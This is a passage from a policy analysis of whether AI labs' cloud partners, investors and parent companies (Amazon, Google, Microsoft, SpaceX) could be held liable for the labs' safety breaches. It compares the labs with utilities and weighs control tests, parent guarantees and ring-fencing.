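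About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic sales they made, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, citing Reuters calculations. The cloud companies' cut may have grown to as much as 35 cents in the first half of 2026, when fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion and cloud sales came to about $7.8 billion. It would be lower if some of those fees went to other partners.

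### What a cloud partner does, and what it can stop

Cloud companies supply the chips on which a lab trains its models. They store a finished model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and run copies of it for customers. They may also sell access to the model through their own service, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where they bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to the lab. Some also invest in the lab. Each activity gives the cloud company a different amount of power over a safety breach.

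Supplying chips gives a cloud company power over training, but many breaches happen later, when a lab skips a test or releases a model it promised to hold back. The cloud company would also need contractual grounds to withdraw its chips. Standard cloud terms usually let the provider suspend a customer that breaks the law, but a $110 billion contract need not follow them. A single supplier also doesn't control all of a lab's computing. In a funding statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner but also lists capacity from Google, Broadcom and SpaceX.

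Running the model gives a cloud company a more useful power, because it can quickly switch off the copies on its own servers. Selling the model gives it a similar power to refuse to list a new release. Either step would stop only that company's part of the breach. If Amazon dropped a Claude model, customers could still buy it from Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. But a refusal would reduce Anthropic's sales and embarrass it, so the threat of one might persuade it to delay the release.

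Non-voting shares give an investor no formal power over a lab. A large investor can still make requests informally, and a lab that hopes for another $15 billion from it will probably listen. This influence is hard to prove, and the investor may never use it to improve safety.

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved the release, by either company, of models above a certain capability. A partner with a seat on such a board can review the evidence before a release and block it. If that board still operates, it is a better reason to hold Microsoft responsible for a breach than Microsoft's 27% stake. The right to launch products first on Azure is much weaker, because it affects where a product first appears, not whether it is released.

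The most detailed official account of these contracts is a staff report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in January 2025. Using the agency's power to demand documents, the staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies held significant equity in the labs and, in some cases, rights to a share of revenue. The cloud companies also had consultation rights, some control over the labs and some exclusivity, all of which varied by deal. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud. The partners shared intellectual property, information about performance and finances, and discounted computing power.

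The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, raise the cost of changing cloud provider and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lack. The report was about competition, so the staff did not examine whether a cloud company could stop an unsafe release. But the contract terms they described are the ones a regulator would look for to prove control or knowledge.

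Since January 2025 the sums have grown enormously, while some of the partners' rights have shrunk. Microsoft has lost its exclusivity, and Claude is sold on all three of the largest clouds. OpenAI has begun phasing out transfers of its most advanced research to Microsoft, apart from what Microsoft needs to sell the products. This protects OpenAI's secrets but means Microsoft will learn less about the models it sells.

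Cloud partners still learn some things about AI developers, such as their prices and computing loads, though these are not safety findings. Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and may gain insight into its operations that helps them compete with it. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios in November 2026 that cloud companies' stakes in AI developers create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

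### Six differences from a utility

| Point of comparison | Utility group | AI lab and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The utility needs one, and the regulator can attach conditions | American labs need none to train or release a model |
| Critical assets | The utility owns its pipes, wires or reactor | The lab owns the model, but cloud companies often own the chips and buildings |
| Relative size | The utility is usually the main business of its group | Amazon's yearly revenue is about twenty times Anthropic's |
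| Who bears a fine | The owners, if the regulator keeps it out of customers' bills | The lab and its shareholders, including any cloud company that holds shares |
| Moving or switching | The pipes cannot move and customers cannot leave | Files can move quickly, but large-scale computing cannot |
| Ties to rivals | A parent rarely owns two suppliers competing for the same homes | Amazon and Microsoft hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic |

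The American government has some power over AI developers even though it does not license them. An IT executive quoted in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) said that a government order in the summer of 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its top models for every customer. But such an order stops a particular model, whereas a licence gives the regulator a continuing relationship with the company, so it can require promises from the owners before anything goes wrong.

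A cloud company often owns the physical assets an AI lab relies on, so a regulator can act on them without the lab's cooperation. Utility regulators don't have this option because the utility itself holds the pipes and must keep them running. An order to a cloud company can shut down a dangerous model even if the lab is abroad, insolvent or defiant. Google and SpaceXAI own much of their own computing, so an order covering that computing would go to the same corporate group that develops the model.

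Cloud companies are tempting targets because they are much larger than their AI partners. Amazon's revenue was about $717 billion in 2025, compared with about $35 billion for Anthropic in the year to September 2026. A typical utility holding company has little money apart from its stake in the utility, so fining the two jointly may not increase the amount regulators can collect, whereas Amazon could always pay. But Amazon has no votes in Anthropic, while a utility's parent chooses its board. Google and SpaceX each have both the money to pay a fine and the power to prevent a breach, but in Anthropic's case these belong to different companies.

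The largest labs can also pay their own fines, which weakens the main economic argument for pursuing anyone else. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. That money would cover the FRONTIER Act's highest daily fine, $10 million, for 36 years. A $30 million fine would take about 0.02% of it, and naming Amazon as a second debtor would not increase the fine.

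Cloud companies that own shares in an AI developer already bear part of any fine on it. If a regulator fined Anthropic $1 billion, Amazon's share of the loss would be about $146 million and Google's $134 million. Anthropic would struggle to pass the fine on to its customers, since they can switch to Gemini or ChatGPT.

If a lab failed, however, its promises to buy computing power would become damages claims by the cloud companies. Those claims would rank ahead of the fine, as the parent's loans did in the earlier bankruptcy example. A lab that has promised to spend $800 billion over the next decade could have plenty of cash today and still leave nothing for the state if it collapsed.

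An AI lab can move more easily than a water company, because someone can copy a model's weights to another country in a day. But serving the model to millions of people takes data centres, and Anthropic warns that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow. A strict law is therefore most likely to drive away small labs, which need less computing. Large labs can still gradually shift new work to cloud companies that scrutinise them less.

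Ties between rivals have no real equivalent in utilities and create the most awkward problem for extending penalties. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, whose Claude and ChatGPT compete with its own Nova models. A law that penalized Amazon for Anthropic's breaches would give Amazon a reason to demand Anthropic's safety reports, which describe what an unreleased model can do and would be useful to a competitor. Amazon might also be quicker to cut off a rival's model on safety grounds than its own. Sending the reports to a regulator or an independent tester, and giving cloud companies only an instruction to stop hosting a model, would avoid both problems.

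### One breach in four structures

Suppose one of these labs commits much the same breach as the hypothetical developer. An outside tester tells the chief executive and the board that the newest model can do what the lab's safety plan forbids, and the chief executive releases it anyway. The lab's main cloud partner, if it has one, starts selling the model on the first day without having seen the finding. On the tenth day the regulator sends the finding to the partner, which keeps selling the model for another twenty days. The fine is $1 million a day, or $30 million in total, and the early release brings in $100 million in extra sales.

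The table shows whom a regulator could reach at each of the four labs if the law recognised control, knowing assistance and benefit as grounds for extending penalties. None of these companies has done anything of the kind.

| Lab | Control | Knowing assistance | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, as sole owner | Nobody outside the group | Google's own profit |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, as sole owner, and perhaps Musk | X, if a separate company that kept offering the model | SpaceX's own profit |
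| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation; Microsoft only on proof of actual influence | Microsoft, from the tenth day | Microsoft, up to $20 million |
| Anthropic | The trust and the founders' company, but not Amazon or Google | The cloud partner, from the tenth day | The cloud companies, about $7 million to $15 million |

A control test would clearly cover Google and SpaceX. Both wholly own their labs, so the EU presumption would apply, and the British schedule would allow a regulator to add the parent. SpaceX's only serious argument would be about timing. If the breach began before February 2026, SpaceX could object, as X.AI Holdings has, that it should not pay for a period when it was not the owner.

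OpenAI's foundation controls the company but owns only about a quarter of its shares. A test based on ownership would miss the foundation, but the British test would include it because it appoints the board. The case against it would be strong if its safety committee had seen the finding, since that committee could have stopped the release. Unlike the charity with few assets in the earlier example, the foundation could pay, though it would have to sell shares and would have less to spend on charity. Microsoft has a larger stake but cannot choose the directors, so a regulator would need evidence that it had influenced OpenAI's conduct in practice, and a revenue share is not evidence of that.

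Anthropic is the hardest case because the trust that elects most of its directors has almost no money. The trust could have replaced a board that ignored the finding, but its special share has no economic value, so a fine on the trust would either go unpaid or fall on Anthropic. Fining the five trustees personally would be worse, because few people would agree to serve if they were exposed to a trillion-dollar company's fines and received none of its profits.

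The founders are wealthy, each holding about 240 million ordinary shares worth around $20 billion at the listing price. But none of them controls the company alone, because four must agree on how to cast their joint vote. A regulator would have to show that they acted together, and it would be fairer to pursue the chief executive for ordering the release than the other six founders for having votes.

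Amazon and Google would not meet any test of control that depends on votes, because they have no voting interests. Ball's draft definition, for example, starts at 25% of voting interests. The Goldman Sachs ruling would not help a regulator either, because Goldman held all the votes in Prysmian when the presumption applied. If lawmakers counted non-voting shares instead, penalties would reach the two companies with the most money to pay them, but Amazon and Google would be paying for decisions they have no right to block.

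Basing liability on knowledge gives a better result for cloud partners. Under a rule like the SEC's, the partner would owe nothing for the first ten days and up to $20 million for the next twenty. This works for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose cloud partners are outside companies. Google's cloud service belongs to the same corporate group as its AI developer, so a knowledge test would not make any additional company liable.

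Presuming that a partner knew of a violation would add the first ten days, and $10 million, to its liability. That might be reasonable for Microsoft if it still had a seat on a joint safety board, but not for Amazon, which sells Claude without any published right to see Claude's test results.

A regulator that assumed each partner earned its usual share of every extra dollar would miscalculate the partners' benefit, which depends on the contracts. Microsoft would earn 20% of $100 million in extra OpenAI sales, or $20 million, but nothing if OpenAI had already reached the annual cap. Cloud companies would handle 44% of Anthropic's extra sales and earn fees of about $7 million at the 2025 rate, or $15 million at the highest rate the 2026 figures suggest. The extra customers would also use more computing power, but Anthropic would pay more for it only if its usage exceeded the minimum it already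 pays for.

Amazon's shares in Anthropic matter much more to it than the fees. A 1% rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.6 billion to the value of Amazon's stake, roughly a hundred times the larger estimate of the fees. If a successful early release had that effect, a $20 million penalty would hardly change Amazon's calculations, but the likely fall in the share price when the public learned of the breach might. Now that Anthropic's shares have a daily price, economists could measure such movements, as Akey and Appel did for factory owners, but they still could not do so for OpenAI.

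### Guarantees without a licence

A parent guarantee is a company's promise to pay its subsidiary's debts if the subsidiary cannot. Regulators can require guarantees without licensing a business. In the United States, owners of underground petrol tanks generally have to show that they could pay for a leak, often up to $1 million per leak, through insurance, a bond, a parent guarantee or other means. They have to notify the authorities about their tanks, but the federal rules don't require a licence to sell petrol.

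An AI law could copy this. A developer whose assets fell below a certain level would have to register a guarantee from its parent before releasing a model above the law's threshold. The guarantee would cover fines as well as damages. The parent would give it directly to the regulator, which would avoid a dispute like California's over whether the regulator could enforce the parents' promises. Nobody would have to prove who controlled whom or why the group set up a separate company.

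A $30 million guarantee for the hypothetical developer with $3 million in the bank would cost its $40 billion parent almost nothing unless the developer broke the rules. This low cost is a strong argument for the guarantee.

An independent start-up with the same $3 million has no parent company to ask for help. If a bond company charged 2% a year, the bond would cost the start-up $600,000 annually, a fifth of its cash, and the bond company might also want collateral. The start-up could turn to its cloud host, but the host would probably ask for shares or exclusivity. Such a deal would deepen the dependence that worried the FTC staff and favour labs that already belong to a large group. A lower requirement for small developers would help, but they are also the least able to pay a fine.

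The main difficulty is enforcing the guarantee requirement. Fining a developer for releasing a model without a guarantee has little effect if the developer already cannot pay its other fines. A utility regulator can threaten to revoke a company's licence. Where AI developers are not licensed, the regulator needs another way to keep a model without a guarantee off the market.

Shipping offers a possible answer. Large ships generally need a U.S. Coast Guard certificate showing that someone can pay for an oil spill, and the authorities can turn away or detain a ship that lacks one. Similarly, a cloud company could have to check the register for the developer's guarantee before serving a model above the threshold, and owe a penalty if it served the model without checking. The company could do this without judging anyone's safety work or reading a competitor's secrets.

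Critics would call this a licence under another name, and they would be partly right, because a developer could not sell its model widely until an official register showed that it had met a condition. But the register would record only whether someone could pay, and no official would decide whether the model was safe. That would leave less room for delay or favouritism, which are common objections to licensing AI. People who want licences so that officials can judge the models will find the scheme too weak.

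The scheme would also miss some developers. A lab that publishes its weights for anyone to download needs no cloud company to distribute them, and a foreign host might ignore the register. Labs with their own data centres would have nobody to check them, though Google and SpaceX are rich enough not to need a guarantee if the law makes the parent liable.

### Ring-fencing a lab

Ring-fencing is harder to apply to AI labs. Its main purpose in utilities is to stop owners taking money out, but investors in AI labs have mostly been putting money in. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held most of it, so a ban on dividends would change nothing at present.

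A group can also drain a lab's resources in other ways. SpaceX decides how much of its computing capacity serves its own lab and how much it rents to Anthropic. It could leave the lab's safety researchers short of chips or overcharge the lab for computing, much as a utility's parent can have the utility overpay a sister company. A ring-fence for AI would therefore need to protect computing power and staff as well as cash.

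OpenAI's experience suggests voluntary pledges may not be enough. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control systems more capable than people. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same year. A legal duty to set aside computing power for safety testing, checked by an auditor, would have been easier to enforce than a pledge. The auditor would still have to decide which work counts as safety testing, and companies would have a reason to define the term broadly.

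The case for making an AI lab a separate company is much weaker than the case for ring-fencing a utility. Google's lab shares chips, data, engineers and products with the rest of Google, so separating them would be expensive. Separation could also reduce what a regulator can collect. Google is now liable for its lab's penalties with all its assets. If a ring-fencing rule made the lab a separate company, Google's liability would be limited, and the lab would have only the money Google chose to give it. The rule would then have to require a parent guarantee to make Google's other assets available again.

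Ring-fencing has more appeal when a parent buys an existing lab, as SpaceX did. A legislature could require the buyer of a large developer to promise to keep paying for the lab's safety work and not to strip its assets. Merger control already gives authorities a chance to ask for such promises, so this would not need a licence. But American merger law is mainly about competition, and an agency that demanded safety promises under it would probably lose in court unless Congress changed the law.

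Neither device can cover the largest losses. Anthropic has warned investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure against, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by International Business Times. A parent guarantee for that amount might go unpaid, because the parent could fail along with the lab. Fines are much smaller and have a legal maximum, so a guarantor knows in advance the most it could have to pay.
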